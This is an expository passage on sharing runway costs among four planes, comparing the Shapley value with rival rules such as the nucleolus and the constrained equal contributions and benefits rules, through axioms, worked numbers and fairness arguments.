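On a runway, marginality and independence of larger costs amount to the same requirement. C adds 13 to the cost if no other plane is present, 5 if only A is, 2 if B is the largest other plane, and nothing if D is present. These amounts depend on the stand-alone costs of A, B and C, and would not change if D needed a runway costing 30. A rule that bases C's share only on C's added costs therefore cannot charge C more when D needs a more expensive runway.

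Like Shapley's theorem, Young's covers rules for all games and needs a separate proof for runways. Márkus and colleagues prove that it holds for runways, and for ditches with branches, by induction on the number of segments with a positive cost. If there are none, the facility is free, and efficiency and symmetry set every payment at zero. If the result holds for up to three segments, it also holds for the four planes, whose runway has four. Erasing the last segment doesn't change what A, B or C adds to the cost of any coalition, so they must pay the same as on the shorter runway. By assumption, those payments are 2, 3 and 4, and efficiency leaves 9 for D. If several users need every segment, they are interchangeable and split the remainder equally. The induction works because an airport problem with one segment erased is still an airport problem.

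### Equal effects of leaving

Reciprocal impact, also known as balanced contributions, compares what two users do to each other's bills. It requires that if one of them left, the other's payment would change by the same amount as if their roles were reversed. For a group $N$ and any two of its members $i$ and $j$,

$$x_i(N)-x_i(N\setminus\{j\})=x_j(N)-x_j(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

The idea comes from Roger Myerson's work in the 1970s. In *Characterizations of the sequential equal contributions rule for the airport problem*, Chun, Hu and Yeh (2012) proved that only the Shapley value satisfies both this principle and efficiency in the airport problem. Their proof does not require assuming that payments are non-negative or stay below stand-alone costs.

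Planes A and D would each raise the other's bill by ⅔ by leaving. If A left, B, C and D would share the first segment three ways, and D's bill would rise from 9 to 9⅔. If D left, the airport would not need the last 5 units of runway, but A would share the first segment with only two others, and its bill would rise from 2 to 2⅔.

| Plane that leaves | Increase for A | Increase for B | Increase for C | Increase for D |
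|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 2/3 | – | 7/6 | 7/6 |
| C | 2/3 | 7/6 | – | 13/6 |
| D | 2/3 | 7/6 | 13/6 | – |

Two planes affect each other's shares only through the segments they both need. If such a segment costs $s$ and has $m$ users, removing either plane raises the other's share of it from $s/m$ to $s/(m-1)$. The total increase is therefore the same whichever of the two is removed.

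Uniqueness follows by induction on the number of users. Efficiency requires a single user to pay its whole stand-alone cost. Suppose the axioms have fixed the payments for every group of three. A would pay 2⅔ if D were absent, and D would pay 9⅔ if A were absent. Reciprocal impact then requires D to pay 7 more than A when all four are present. By the same comparison, B must pay 1 more than A, and C must pay 2 more than A. The four payments add up to four times A's payment plus 10, and this total must be 18, so A pays 2.

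Equal division fails the test. D's bill would rise from 4.5 to 6 if A left, but A's would fall from 4.5 to about 4.33 if D left.

Reciprocal impact appeals to people who see cost sharing as an exchange of favours, in which each airline does as much for another as it gets back. But the axiom measures these favours in money. An increase of 2/3 is a third of A's bill and about 7 per cent of D's, so someone who judges burdens in proportion to the bill would not call these effects equal.

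### No subsidies for cost increases

Thomson reports another characterisation from Aadland and Kolpin (1998), in *Shared irrigation costs*. It extends the no-subsidy condition from the cost of a facility to increases in that cost. Suppose some segments become more expensive and none becomes cheaper, so that the stand-alone costs rise from $c$ to $c'$ and the payments change from $x$ to $x'$. With users in order of need, incremental no-subsidy requires

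$$\sum_{j\le i}(x'_j-x_j)\le c'_i-c_i\quad\text{for every } i.$$

When costs rise, the combined payment of the $i$ smallest users may not rise by more than the increase in the cost of a runway for them alone. If the last segment goes 4 over budget, the cost of a runway for A, B and C does not change, so their combined payment may not rise.

The theorem needs two more axioms. Order preservation requires that a user with a greater need pay at least as much as one with a smaller need, and monotonicity requires that no bill fall when segments become more expensive. In Thomson's formulation, only the Shapley value satisfies all three. (Aadland and Kolpin also required that larger users save at least as much as smaller ones, which Thomson's formulation does not need.)

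The proof again builds the runway in steps. Under order preservation, users with equal needs pay equally, so the four planes each pay 2 for the segment they all need. Adding the next segment doesn't change A's stand-alone cost of 8. Incremental no-subsidy then prevents A's bill from rising and monotonicity prevents it from falling, so A still pays 2 and the others pay 3 each. The remaining steps match those in the table for independence of larger costs.

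Suppose the segment shared by B, C and D costs 6 instead of 3. Incremental no-subsidy alone would allow B to pay the whole increase. B would then pay 6 and C only 4, which order preservation rules out. Under the Shapley value, each of the three pays 1 more.

An ordinary no-subsidy condition does not have the same effect. The constrained equal contributions rule satisfies it at every stage, yet when D's need rises from 13 to 18, A, B and C together pay 3.25 more for a stretch that none of them needs. (Thomson's 2014 overview of rules and their properties credits this rule with incremental no-subsidy, but these numbers show that it fails.)

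### A minimum payment and a consistent bill

Chun, Kayi and Yeh (2008), in *Consistency and the sequential equal contributions rule for airport problems*, start from a lower bound on what each user pays. The axiom requires user $i$ to pay at least $c_i/n$, which is what an equal split would charge each user if all $n$ users had the same need as user $i$. For the four planes, the minimum payments are 2, 2.75, 3.25 and 4.5.

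Their cost monotonicity axiom requires that nobody else's bill rise when one user comes to need more runway. The remaining axiom, consistency, applies when the smallest user, A, pays its share and leaves. Every other user also needs A's stretch of runway, so A's payment of 2 reduces the stand-alone costs of B, C and D to 9, 11 and 16. Consistency requires the rule to charge these three the same amounts under the reduced costs as it did in the original problem.

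The proof starts with A's bill. If all four planes needed only A's runway, the minimum payments would add up to the full cost of 8, so each plane would pay 2. As the other planes' needs grow to their actual size, one at a time, cost monotonicity prevents A's bill from rising above 2, and the lower bound prevents it from falling below 2. Once A has paid and left, B has the smallest stand-alone cost of the three remaining users, 9, so it pays a third of that, 3. After B leaves, C and D have stand-alone costs of 8 and 13. C pays 4, and D pays the remaining 9.

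Each axiom excludes a particular alternative. The constrained equal contributions rule satisfies the lower bound and consistency but not cost monotonicity, as A's rise from 3.25 to 4.33 showed. Splitting each segment by weights of 5 for A and 1 for the others charges B 2, below its minimum of 2.75. Charging A, B and C their minimum payments and D the remaining 10 isn't consistent, because B would owe 2.75 in the original problem but 3 once A had paid and left.

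Chun and colleagues consider consistency for the smallest user uncontroversial, and almost every rule in Thomson's survey satisfies it, so by itself it gives little reason to prefer the Shapley value. In their 2012 paper, Chun, Hu and Yeh replaced it with the requirement that when a newcomer joins, the bills of all users with needs at least as great as the newcomer's change by the same amount. Once A's bill is 2, this requirement also determines the other bills. If A left, B, C and D would together pay 2 more, so each must pay 2/3 less when A is present.

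### What the agreement proves

Fragnelli and Marina (2010), in *An axiomatic characterization of the Baker-Thompson rule*, derived the same rule from another set of fairness criteria. The case for segment splitting therefore doesn't depend on additivity. A defender can also argue that principles about extensions, departures and overruns are unlikely to lead to the same payments by coincidence.

If exactly one rule satisfies a list of axioms, accepting the whole list is the same as accepting the rule. Any two lists that single out the Shapley value are therefore equivalent as wholes, however different their individual axioms look. A new characterisation strengthens the case for the Shapley value only if people find its axioms convincing without having the resulting shares in mind.

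Many of these axioms also share the premise that users owe nothing for segments they do not need. Independence of larger costs is close to a direct statement of it. On a runway, marginality is the same requirement, and it makes the dummy axiom unnecessary because a plane that adds nothing to any coalition's cost must pay what it would on a free runway, where everyone pays zero. Incremental no-subsidy and cost monotonicity each prevent A's bill from rising when only others need more. Someone who believes that A should help to pay for D's extension will reject all four axioms for the same reason, so counting them as four separate arguments would exaggerate the support for these shares.

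In *Environmental Determinants of Cost Sharing*, a study of irrigation ditches, Aadland and Kolpin (2001) similarly observe that the axioms for segment splitting differ from those for averaging the total cost mainly in protecting small users from large ones. They write that either method may be "optimal", depending on the axioms one prefers.

Independence of larger costs, the premise these theorems share, does not determine the shares on its own. The priority rule that charges the planes 0, 11, 0 and 7 also satisfies it. The theorems also require equal treatment of users with equal needs. Some lists of axioms include this as symmetry, while in others it follows from order preservation or from the lower bound. Objections to equal treatment therefore apply to these theorems as much as to Shapley's own.

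Reciprocal impact offers more independent support, because it does not refer to segments or who needs them. If a plane that needs no runway shares the airport with D, the axiom and efficiency together imply that it pays nothing, so this need not be assumed. But the axiom, combined with efficiency, does assume that two users should split their savings equally. With only A and B present, sharing saves 8 compared with two separate runways, so each saves 4, and A pays 4 and B pays 7. The nucleolus and the constrained equal benefits rule, which equalises savings, give the same answer for two users. They differ from the Shapley value only when there are three or more, so their supporters could accept what reciprocal impact implies for pairs and reject its extension to larger groups.

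Other rules also have characterisations. Hu, Tsay and Yeh's *A study of the nucleolus in the nested cost-sharing problem* (2018) shows that the nucleolus is the only rule that satisfies equal treatment, a different form of consistency, and the requirement that the largest user pay for any growth in its own need. Aadland and Kolpin (1998) show that, among rules that satisfy order preservation, monotonicity and the no-subsidy condition, only the constrained equal contributions rule makes the largest bill as small as possible (D pays 5). They also show that if larger users must, in addition, save at least as much as smaller ones, only the Shapley value makes the largest bill as large as possible (D pays 9).

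The theorems show what a critic of the Shapley shares has to accept, but counting those on each side cannot decide between such rules. Anyone who wants A to pay more than 2, while still charging equal users equally, must let A's bill depend on how much more the other planes need. Someone who wants total payments to be as equal as possible may accept this, but A's operator has reason to object, because its bill could rise when a competitor buys a bigger aircraft.

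## Rival rules and what each one makes equal

The Shapley value splits the cost of each runway segment equally among the planes that need it. Its main rivals equalize something else, such as each plane's total payment or the amount it saves by sharing. For planes A, B, C and D, whose own runways would cost 8, 11, 13 and 18, the charges under every rule total exactly 18. All the rules also charge planes with equal needs the same amount, but they divide the bill very differently.

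### Equal total payments

The constrained equal contributions rule divides the cost equally except where the no-subsidy condition prevents it. Thomson describes it as a gradual collection in which the airport raises every plane's payment at the same rate until some group of the smallest planes has together paid the full cost of the runway that group needs. Those planes stop paying, and the others continue until the airport has collected the full cost.

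A alone would reach its limit at 8. A and B would reach theirs at 11/2 = 5.5 each, A, B and C at 13/3 = 4.33 each, and all four planes at 18/4 = 4.5 each. The lowest of these figures is 4.33, so A, B and C each pay that amount and D pays the remaining 5.

This is the best outcome for D that the no-subsidy condition allows. D pays for the last segment, which nobody else needs, and nothing towards the first 13 units of cost. A, B and C together pay what their own runway would cost, so as a group they gain nothing from sharing with D.

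The smaller planes help pay for increases in the cost of D's runway until that cost reaches 17.33, and D alone pays for any increase beyond that.

Aadland and Kolpin defend the rule on the ground that, among rules that satisfy order preservation, monotonicity and the no-subsidy condition, it alone minimizes the gap between the largest and smallest bills. The gap is 0.67 here, compared with 7 under the Shapley value. They also showed that the rule agrees with a general solution that Dutta and Ray proposed in 1989. In an airport game, that solution is the only core division in which, for every number $k$, the $k$ smallest payments add up to at least as much as in any other core division. The rule is therefore the only choice for someone who wants bills as equal as stability permits.

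### Equal savings

The constrained equal benefits rule looks at what each plane gains from sharing. Every user pays

$$x_i=\max\{c_i-\beta,\;0\},$$

where the airport chooses $\beta$ so that the payments add up to the full cost. Four separate runways would cost 50 and the shared one costs 18, so sharing saves 32, or 8 per plane. Subtracting 8 from each stand-alone cost gives payments of 0, 3, 5 and 10.

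A pays nothing because its own runway would have cost 8, the same amount that everyone saves under this rule. If A's runway had cost 6, equal savings would have been 7.5 each, and the airport would have had to pay A 1.5 to use the runway. The rule does not allow such payments, so A would pay nothing and save 6, and the others would save 8 each.

Unlike equal contributions, equal savings protect the smaller planes when D needs a longer runway. The extension adds as much to the cost of the shared runway as to the cost of separate ones, so the total saving stays the same and D pays for the whole extension. But if the segment that only C and D need costs 6 instead of 2, sharing it saves more, and B gets an equal part of the saving even though it does not need the segment. B's bill falls from 3 to 1.67. Under constrained equal contributions, the same change raises B's bill from 4.33 to 5.5, and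 under the Shapley value B pays 3 either way.

The savings rule also has a counterpart in general game theory. Sudhölter's *The Modified Nucleolus* (1997) introduced a solution that takes account of both what a coalition can achieve and what it can block. It minimizes the differences in dissatisfaction between pairs of coalitions. Potters and Sudhölter later proved that for airport games this solution gives the same result as the constrained equal benefits rule.

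### The widest margin for every coalition

A coalition saves money by sharing a facility if its members together pay less than their own facility would cost. If it saves nothing, it has no financial reason to stay. The nucleolus, which Schmeidler defined in 1969, makes the smallest saving of any coalition as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

For the four planes, the coalitions of three determine the division. A runway for A, B and C would cost 13, and one for any of the other three coalitions, which all include D, would cost 18. These costs add up to 67. Each plane belongs to three of the four coalitions, so the coalitions' payments add up to 3 × 18 = 54 however the planes divide the bill. Their savings therefore total 67 − 54 = 13. The coalition that saves least can save at most 13/4 = 3.25, and only if all four save that amount.

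A coalition of three that includes D saves what the fourth plane pays. A, B and C therefore pay 3.25 each, and D pays 8.25. Every smaller coalition saves more than 3.25, so this allocation is the nucleolus. Under the Shapley value, the coalition that saves least is B, C and D, which saves only 2 because A pays 2.

In general the nucleolus requires a long series of calculations, but Thomson reports a short formula for runways, due to Sönmez. The smallest user pays

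$$x_1=\min\left\{\frac{c_1}{2},\frac{c_2}{3},\dots,\frac{c_{n-1}}{n}\right\}.$$

Under the nucleolus, A pays the smallest of 8/2, 11/3 and 13/4, which is 3.25. The airport then subtracts A's payment from the other stand-alone costs and repeats the step for B, and then for C. D, the largest user, pays the rest. The constrained equal contributions rule uses almost the same formula, but its denominators are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and it includes a term for $c_n$. The nucleolus has no such term, so if D's need grows further, D alone pays the increase.

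### Equal proportions and separate segments

Proportional division charges each of the four planes 36 per cent (18/50) of its stand-alone cost, so each saves 64 per cent. The charges are 2.88, 3.96, 4.68 and 6.48.

Charging in proportion to stand-alone costs can break the no-subsidy condition. If D's runway cost 24, everyone would pay 24/56 of their stand-alone cost, and A, B and C would together pay 13.71 when the runway they need costs only 13. The constrained proportional rule caps their payments at 13/32 of their stand-alone costs and charges D the remaining 11. Thomson sets out this rule in his survey but gives no characterisation of the rule, and he knew of no earlier attempt to apply proportionality to airport problems.

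Another rule, which Thomson calls the sequential full contributions rule, makes each plane's payment equal to the cost of its own extra segment of runway. A pays 8, B pays 3, C pays 2 and D pays 5, as if the planes arrived from smallest to largest and each paid for the extension it needed. Larger planes therefore use A's stretch of runway without helping to pay for it.

Planes with the same need split the cost of their common segment, which makes the rule very sensitive to small differences. If A and B both needed a runway costing 8, each would pay 4. If B instead needed one costing 8.01, A would pay 8 and B would pay 0.01.

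*Cost Sharing in Chains and Other Fixed Trees* (Hougaard, Tvede and Østerdal, 2013) proves that, where no two users have the same need, this is the only rule with two properties. First, a user's bill doesn't depend on how many larger users there are or what they need. Second, a user with a more expensive segment pays at least as much as one with a cheaper segment. If two users' segments cost 8 each, the second property requires them to pay equally, so each pays 8. The first property then keeps the smaller user's bill at 8 whatever the larger user's segment costs. The second property seems reasonable when each user occupies its own segment, but less so for a runway, where D uses all four segments.

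### The divisions and axioms compared

| Rule | A | B | C | D | What it makes equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | Payments within each segment |
| Constrained equal contributions | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5 | Total payments, within the no-subsidy limits |
| Constrained equal benefits | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Savings, if nobody receives money |
| Nucleolus | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 8.25 | Margins of the coalitions nearest to breaking point |
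| Constrained proportional | 2.88 | 3.96 | 4.68 | 6.48 | Payment as a fraction of stand-alone cost, within the no-subsidy limits |
| Own segment only | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Each payment and the cost of that plane's own segment |

The table below compares these rules on several axioms. In its last column, the entries for the largest user's growth, more expensive segments and larger users' needs hold only if no two planes have the same need.

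| Axiom | Shapley value | Equal contributions | Equal benefits | Nucleolus | Proportional | Own segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A larger user pays at least as much as a smaller one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The largest user pays for all further growth in its need | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nobody else's bill rises when one user needs more | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
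| No bill falls when segments become more expensive | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A bill does not depend on how much larger users need | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| The other bills stay the same if the smallest user pays and leaves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multiplying everyone's landings by the same number leaves each operator's total unchanged | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

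The last axiom in the table matters because airports usually charge per movement. Suppose each of the four planes lands 100 times instead of once, and the airport treats every landing as a separate user. Under the Shapley value, the operators' totals remain 2, 3, 4 and 9. Under the nucleolus, they change to about 4.32 each for A, B and C and 5.04 for D, almost the same as under constrained equal contributions. This happens because the denominators in the formula for A's payment become 101, 201 and 301, so the extra 1 makes little difference.

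Equal savings move in the opposite direction. Each landing by D now counts as avoiding a separate runway costing 18, which makes the total saving so large that an equal share exceeds what A, B or C would pay alone. They pay nothing, and D pays all 18. Four landings each are enough for this result. The calculation shows that the constrained equal benefits rule fails this axiom, although Thomson's 2014 overview credits the rule with it. An airport that wants to use the nucleolus or equal savings must therefore first decide whether its users are landings, aircraft or airlines. This choice can change the bills more than the choice between the two rules.

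### What a departing user has paid for

Consistency axioms require the other users' bills to stay the same when one user pays and leaves. If the smallest user leaves, its payment reduces everyone else's stand-alone cost.

In *Airport Problems and Consistent Solution Rules* (working paper 1995, journal version 1999), Potters and Sudhölter showed that if a rule satisfies a weak form of consistency and never charges anyone more than their stand-alone cost, its allocations are in the core. Suppose the stand-alone costs of A and B are 8 and 11. A pays at most 8. Once A has left, B pays at most 11 minus A's payment, so together they pay at most 11. Repeating this step for each remaining user gives the full no-subsidy condition.

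The constrained proportional rule is the exception in the table. If A paid 2.88 and left, it would reduce B's bill from 3.96 to 3.68. The rule stays in the core only because its definition includes the no-subsidy limits.

The remaining costs are harder to work out when C leaves. D needs all of C's runway, so C's payment reduces D's stand-alone cost by the full amount. The effect on A and B depends on which part of the runway C paid for.

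Left-endpoint subtraction, which Thomson calls uniform subtraction, credits the payment to the start of the runway. Everyone uses this part, so all the remaining stand-alone costs fall by the full payment, though not below zero. Right-endpoint subtraction, which Thomson calls downstream subtraction, credits the payment to the far end of C's stretch. A and B benefit only if the payment is large enough to reach back into the part they need.

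Under the constrained equal benefits rule, C pays 5. Left-endpoint subtraction reduces the stand-alone costs of A, B and D to 3, 6 and 13, so they each save 3 and pay 0, 3 and 10, as before. Under right-endpoint subtraction, the costs become 8, 8 and 13, and the payments change.

| Rule | A, B and D before C leaves | After left-endpoint subtraction | After right-endpoint subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
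| Constrained equal benefits | 0, 3, 10 | 0, 3, 10 | 2.67, 2.67, 7.67 |
| Nucleolus | 3.25, 3.25, 8.25 | 2.38, 2.69, 9.69 | 3.25, 3.25, 8.25 |
| Shapley value | 2, 3, 9 | 1.33, 2.83, 9.83 | 2.67, 3.17, 8.17 |

The Shapley value fails both tests, but only because neither test credits the departing user's payment to the segments it was charged for. C's payment of 4 consists of 2 for the first segment and 1 for each of the next two. Crediting these amounts to those segments leaves A, B and D with stand-alone costs of 6, 8 and 14, and their Shapley shares are again 2, 3 and 9. The same holds whichever user leaves, because when one of $m$ users sharing a segment pays its share and leaves, the remaining $m-1$ users each owe the same amount as before. Consistency alone therefore doesn't favour any of these three rules, since each satisfies it under a different view of what the departing user's payment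 covers.

The best-known characterisations of constrained equal benefits and the nucleolus also differ in this choice. Hu, Tsay and Yeh (2012), in *Axiomatic and strategic justifications for the constrained equal benefits rule*, used a bilateral form of left-endpoint consistency, in which all but two users leave. In Thomson's statement of their theorem, constrained equal benefits is the only rule that satisfies this property, equal treatment of equals, and the requirement that the largest user pay for growth in its own need. Hu and colleagues' 2018 theorem for the nucleolus replaces left-endpoint consistency with right-endpoint consistency.

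Both proofs rely on the other two axioms determining the payments in every problem with two users. If A and B both needed a runway costing 8, they would pay 4 each. If B's runway cost then rose to 11, B would pay the extra 3, so the payments would become 4 and 7. With two users, the smaller one always pays half of its stand-alone cost.

To apply this to a larger group, keep any user $i$ and the largest user $n$, and let everyone else pay and leave. The others have paid $c_n-x_i-x_n$ in total. Under left-endpoint subtraction, $i$ still needs a runway costing $c_i$ minus that total, and it pays half of what remains:

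$$x_i=\tfrac12\bigl[c_i-(c_n-x_i-x_n)\bigr],\qquad\text{so}\qquad c_i-x_i=c_n-x_n .$$

Under the constrained equal benefits rule, user $i$ saves the same amount as the largest user. If the others have already paid for everything that $i$ needs, $i$ pays nothing.

Under right-endpoint subtraction, the same step makes $i$'s payment equal to the smallest saving among the groups that include $i$ but not $n$ and consist of the smallest users up to some point in the line. Among the four planes, A alone saves 4.75, A and B save 4.5, and A, B and C save 3.25. The last group has the smallest saving and includes all three planes, so each pays 3.25.

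Potters and Sudhölter had proved earlier versions of both theorems without assuming efficiency. Efficiency follows from their other assumptions, because a single user must pay for all growth in its need from zero, which is its full stand-alone cost, and consistency extends this to larger groups. Potters and Sudhölter also assumed that multiplying all costs by a number multiplies all payments by the same number. Thomson reports that Hwang and Yeh (2012) showed that the nucleolus theorem doesn't need this assumption.

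The constrained equal contributions rule also satisfies right-endpoint consistency. Unlike the nucleolus, it makes smaller users help pay for growth in the largest user's need. Someone who accepts right-endpoint consistency must therefore still choose between the two rules, based on whether D should bear the cost of its own growth alone.

### Two further alternatives

The core-center is the average of all the divisions that meet the no-subsidy condition, which together form the core, with each division counted equally. Bernárdez Ferradás and colleagues describe it as the core's centre of gravity. For the four planes it gives about 2.83, 3.16, 3.50 and 8.50. The Shapley value is also an average over the core, but it uses only the corners and weights each by the number of arrival orders that produce it. The core-center does not rely on imaginary arrivals, but its payments are harder to explain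 on an invoice because they come from the volume of a geometric figure instead of the cost of particular segments. It also takes longer to compute, and calculations can be slow above 150 users, according to the manual.

Hougaard and colleagues propose a family of rules in which a user's payment doesn't depend on how many larger users there are. They start from shared facilities in which each user occupies its own section. In their example, three airlines use a gate in turn for 5, 2 and 5 hours. Passengers can also use the gate's facilities before their own airline's slot begins. If each hour costs 1, the Shapley value charges the airlines 1.67, 2.67 and 7.67. These payments don't reflect the fact that the middle airline has the shortest slot.

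Under their rules, each user except the last pays a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of its own segment and of any debt left by smaller users:

$$x_i=\lambda\,\bigl(c_i-x_1-\dots-x_{i-1}\bigr)\quad\text{for } i<n .$$

The last user pays the rest. With $\lambda=1/2$, the airlines at the gate pay 2.5, 2.25 and 7.25, and planes A to D pay 4, 3.5, 2.75 and 7.75. If $\lambda=1$, each plane pays for its own segment, and if $\lambda=0$, D pays everything. Hougaard and colleagues prove that these are the only rules that satisfy three axioms: a user's bill does not depend on how many larger users there are or what they need, the other bills stay the same when the smallest user pays and leaves, and payments rise in proportion to costs.

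If a hundred larger planes began to use the runway, A's bill would stay at 4, whereas its Shapley share would fall to 8/104, or about 0.08. Making A's bill independent of larger users conflicts with the principle that larger users should pay at least as much as smaller ones. If A pays 2 and ten planes with needs close to D's use the runway, A's bill can't fall and each larger plane must pay at least 2, so the airport collects at least 22 for a runway costing about 18. The same problem arises for any positive payment by A if there are enough larger planes. The only rule that satisfies both principles charges the largest user the full cost.

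The no-subsidy condition does not help to choose between these allocations, because no group of planes could save money by building its own runway under any of them. A runway for the three smaller planes alone would cost 13. Together they pay 8 under equal savings, 9 under the Shapley value, 9.75 under the nucleolus, 11.52 under the proportional rule, and the full 13 under constrained equal contributions or when each plane pays only for its own segment. A's bill ranges from 0 to 8.

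## Is an equal split fair when needs differ?

Under the Shapley value, D pays towards four segments and A towards only one, so a plane that needs more runway already pays more. The cost of each segment is split equally only among the planes that need it. None of those planes makes the segment more expensive than the others do, so on this view there is no cost-based reason to charge them differently for it.

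### Segments as shared facilities

Dubey (2024), in *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value*, built a general justification of the Shapley value on this idea. He starts with a list of facilities. Each user must use certain facilities and has no choice in the matter. Each facility $k$ has a fixed cost $\gamma(k)$, which stays the same however many users it has and whoever they are. Dubey calls such a facility "user-blind". He then applies two principles. Nobody pays for a facility they do not use, and all the users of a facility pay the same, because its cost gives no reason to distinguish between them. If $m(k)$ users need facility $k$, user $i$ pays

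$$x_i=\sum_{k\text{ used by }i}\frac{\gamma(k)}{m(k)} .$$

For the four planes, the facilities are the segments costing 8, 3, 2 and 5, and the payments are 2, 3, 4 and 9. Dubey proves that every cooperative game can be written as such a list, if some facilities may have negative costs, and that the formula always gives the Shapley value. Two lists for the same game can differ only in trivial ways, such as recording one facility as two with the same users, so both give the same payments.

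In an earlier version, *Equitable Solutions in Game Representations and the Shapley Value* (2018), Dubey says he asked high school students, fashion designers, actors, businessmen and politicians, and they all gave this answer. He doesn't give numbers. His question also covered only the facilities, their costs and who must use them, so people had little reason to treat the users of a facility differently.

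Dubey calls the users of a facility "identical", meaning only that its cost does not depend on which of them use it. In this sense, a jet with 300 passengers and a propeller plane with 10 are identical on the first segment of the runway. He relies on an axiom from Shapley's 1951 working paper, that the division depends only on what each coalition would cost. Accepting this axiom means ignoring what the users earn, how often they land and why they fly.

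Dubey accepts that the reason for splitting a facility's cost equally no longer holds if the cost depends on who uses it, but he points out that adding facilities to the list can solve the problem. Suppose the first segment costs 8 only because D is heavy and would cost 6 without D. The airport can list the segment as two facilities, a basic surface costing 6 that all four planes need and a reinforcement costing 2 that only D needs. The bills become 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 10.5. The defence can therefore account for any difference between users that affects the airport's costs, but whether other differences should count remains in dispute.

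### What A and D can each complain about

A's operator can complain that A pays 2 for the first segment, the same as D, although D may gain far more from it. D's operator can complain that D alone pays for the last segment and bears half the total cost, although it is only one of four users.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Saving compared with going alone | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
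| Payment as a percentage of stand-alone cost | 25 | 27 | 31 | 50 |

Measured by the amount saved, A does worst. Measured by payment as a share of stand-alone cost, A does best and D does worst.

The same conflict arises on every runway. A user's payment divided by its stand-alone cost is an average of the fractions $1/n$, $1/(n-1)$ and so on, one for each segment it needs, weighted by the segments' costs. The fractions grow with each further segment because fewer users share it, so the average can't fall as needs grow. The amount saved can't fall either, because a user saves something on each additional segment it shares and loses nothing on one it needs alone. Larger users therefore always save at least as much money as smaller ones, but never get a larger percentage discount.

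Neither measure shows how much a user benefits from the runway. A saves 6 only if it would otherwise have paid 8 for its own runway. If landing is worth only 5 to A, it would not have built one, and it gains 3 from sharing. If landing is worth 100 to D, D gains 91. Thomson considers equal treatment natural in many applications but not all, because users with the same needs may earn different profits or, if they are ranchers, irrigate different areas of land.

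### Who should answer for a large need?

Moulin and Vohra (2003), in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, contrast two common but incompatible principles of fairness. The first, expressed by the dummy axiom, is that nobody should pay for costs they are not responsible for. The second is that users with equal demands should pay the same, even if one user's demand is more expensive to meet. Postal services use both principles, charging the same to deliver a letter in the city or the countryside despite the difference in cost, but more for a letter abroad.

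Moulin and Sprumont (2002), in *Responsibility and Cross-Subsidization in Cost Sharing*, developed a theory from each principle. In both theories, users are responsible for how much they demand. Under full responsibility, they are also responsible for how expensive their demand is to meet, whereas under partial responsibility two users who demand the same amount always pay the same. Suppose A and D each rent a hangar, and A's hangar costs 1 and D's costs 5. They pay 1 and 5 under full responsibility, but under partial responsibility they pay 3 each, so A subsidises D.

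For a runway, the answer depends on what counts as a user's demand. Suppose each plane demands landings and D's happen to be the most expensive to provide. D could be held fully or only partially responsible for the cost of its landings. In a later survey, *Fair allocation of production externalities* (2007), Moulin and Sprumont list the methods that follow from each view. Full responsibility leads to the Shapley–Shubik, Aumann–Shapley and subsidy-free serial methods, and partial responsibility leads to the cross-subsidising serial method and a family of quasi-proportional methods.

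The table applies four of these methods to the four planes. The Shapley–Shubik method treats all of a plane's landings as one user, while the whole-unit version of the Aumann–Shapley method treats each landing as a separate user. The cross-subsidising serial method works upwards from the smallest number of landings and splits each increase in cost equally among the planes with more landings. Proportional division is the simplest quasi-proportional method.

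| Method | Responsibility | Payments if each plane lands once | Payments if A lands five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | Full | 2, 3, 4, 9 | 2, 3, 4, 9 |
| Aumann–Shapley | Full | 2, 3, 4, 9 | 5, 2, 3, 8 |
| Cross-subsidising serial | Partial | 4.5 each | 4.5 each |
| Proportional to landings | Partial | 4.5 each | 11.25, 2.25, 2.25, 2.25 |

If each user lands once, both methods based on partial responsibility divide the cost equally, which violates the no-subsidy condition on this runway. If A lands five times and the airport divides the cost in proportion to landings, A pays 11.25, more than a runway for A alone would cost.

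Now suppose each plane demands a length of runway. The cost then depends only on the longest length demanded, so equal demands are equally expensive, whoever makes them. When applied to lengths instead of landings, the cross-subsidising serial method splits the cost of each segment equally among the planes that need it, which gives the Shapley shares of 2, 3, 4 and 9. A supporter of partial responsibility can therefore accept the Shapley shares if runway length is something an airline orders, but not if it is only a circumstance that makes some landings more expensive.

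Airlines usually choose their aircraft, which supports holding them responsible for the runway length they need. The case is weaker for an airline whose only route is too long for small planes, and weaker still for a household that needs extra water because someone is ill. Billette de Villemeur and Leroux (2016), in *Accounting for Needs when Sharing Costs*, look for water and electricity rates that do not penalise households for greater needs but still hold them responsible for what they consume. They show that money subsidies can't achieve this if payments must exactly cover the cost. They characterise two families of rules, one that gives priority to compensating for needs and one to responsibility. To use such a rule at an airport, someone would have to judge how much of D's runway length is a need and how much is a business decision.

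A compromise might make A help pay for the segment that B, C and D need, while D alone pays for the segment that only it needs. Moulin and Vohra prove that no such rule can be additive for all cost functions and avoid negative payments. If an additive rule without negative payments charges one user the whole cost whenever nobody else causes any, it must satisfy the full dummy axiom.

Suppose B needs one facility costing 3, C needs another costing 3, and A needs neither, so A pays nothing towards them. Every coalition would face the same total cost if we replaced them with one facility that costs 3 when B or C is present and another that costs 3 only when both are. By additivity, A's payments for these two replacement facilities must add up to zero. Neither payment can be negative, so both are zero, and A pays nothing for the facility that B and C share.

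### Giving some users more weight

One way to recognise differences between users of the same segment is the weighted sequential equal contributions rule, which splits its cost in proportion to their weights. User $i$ pays

$$x_i=\sum_{j=1}^{i}(c_j-c_{j-1})\,\frac{w_i}{w_j+w_{j+1}+\dots+w_n} .$$

Suppose A, B and C each have a weight of 1 and D has a weight of 3, because the airport believes D benefits three times as much from a landing.

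| Segment cost | Total weight of its users | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
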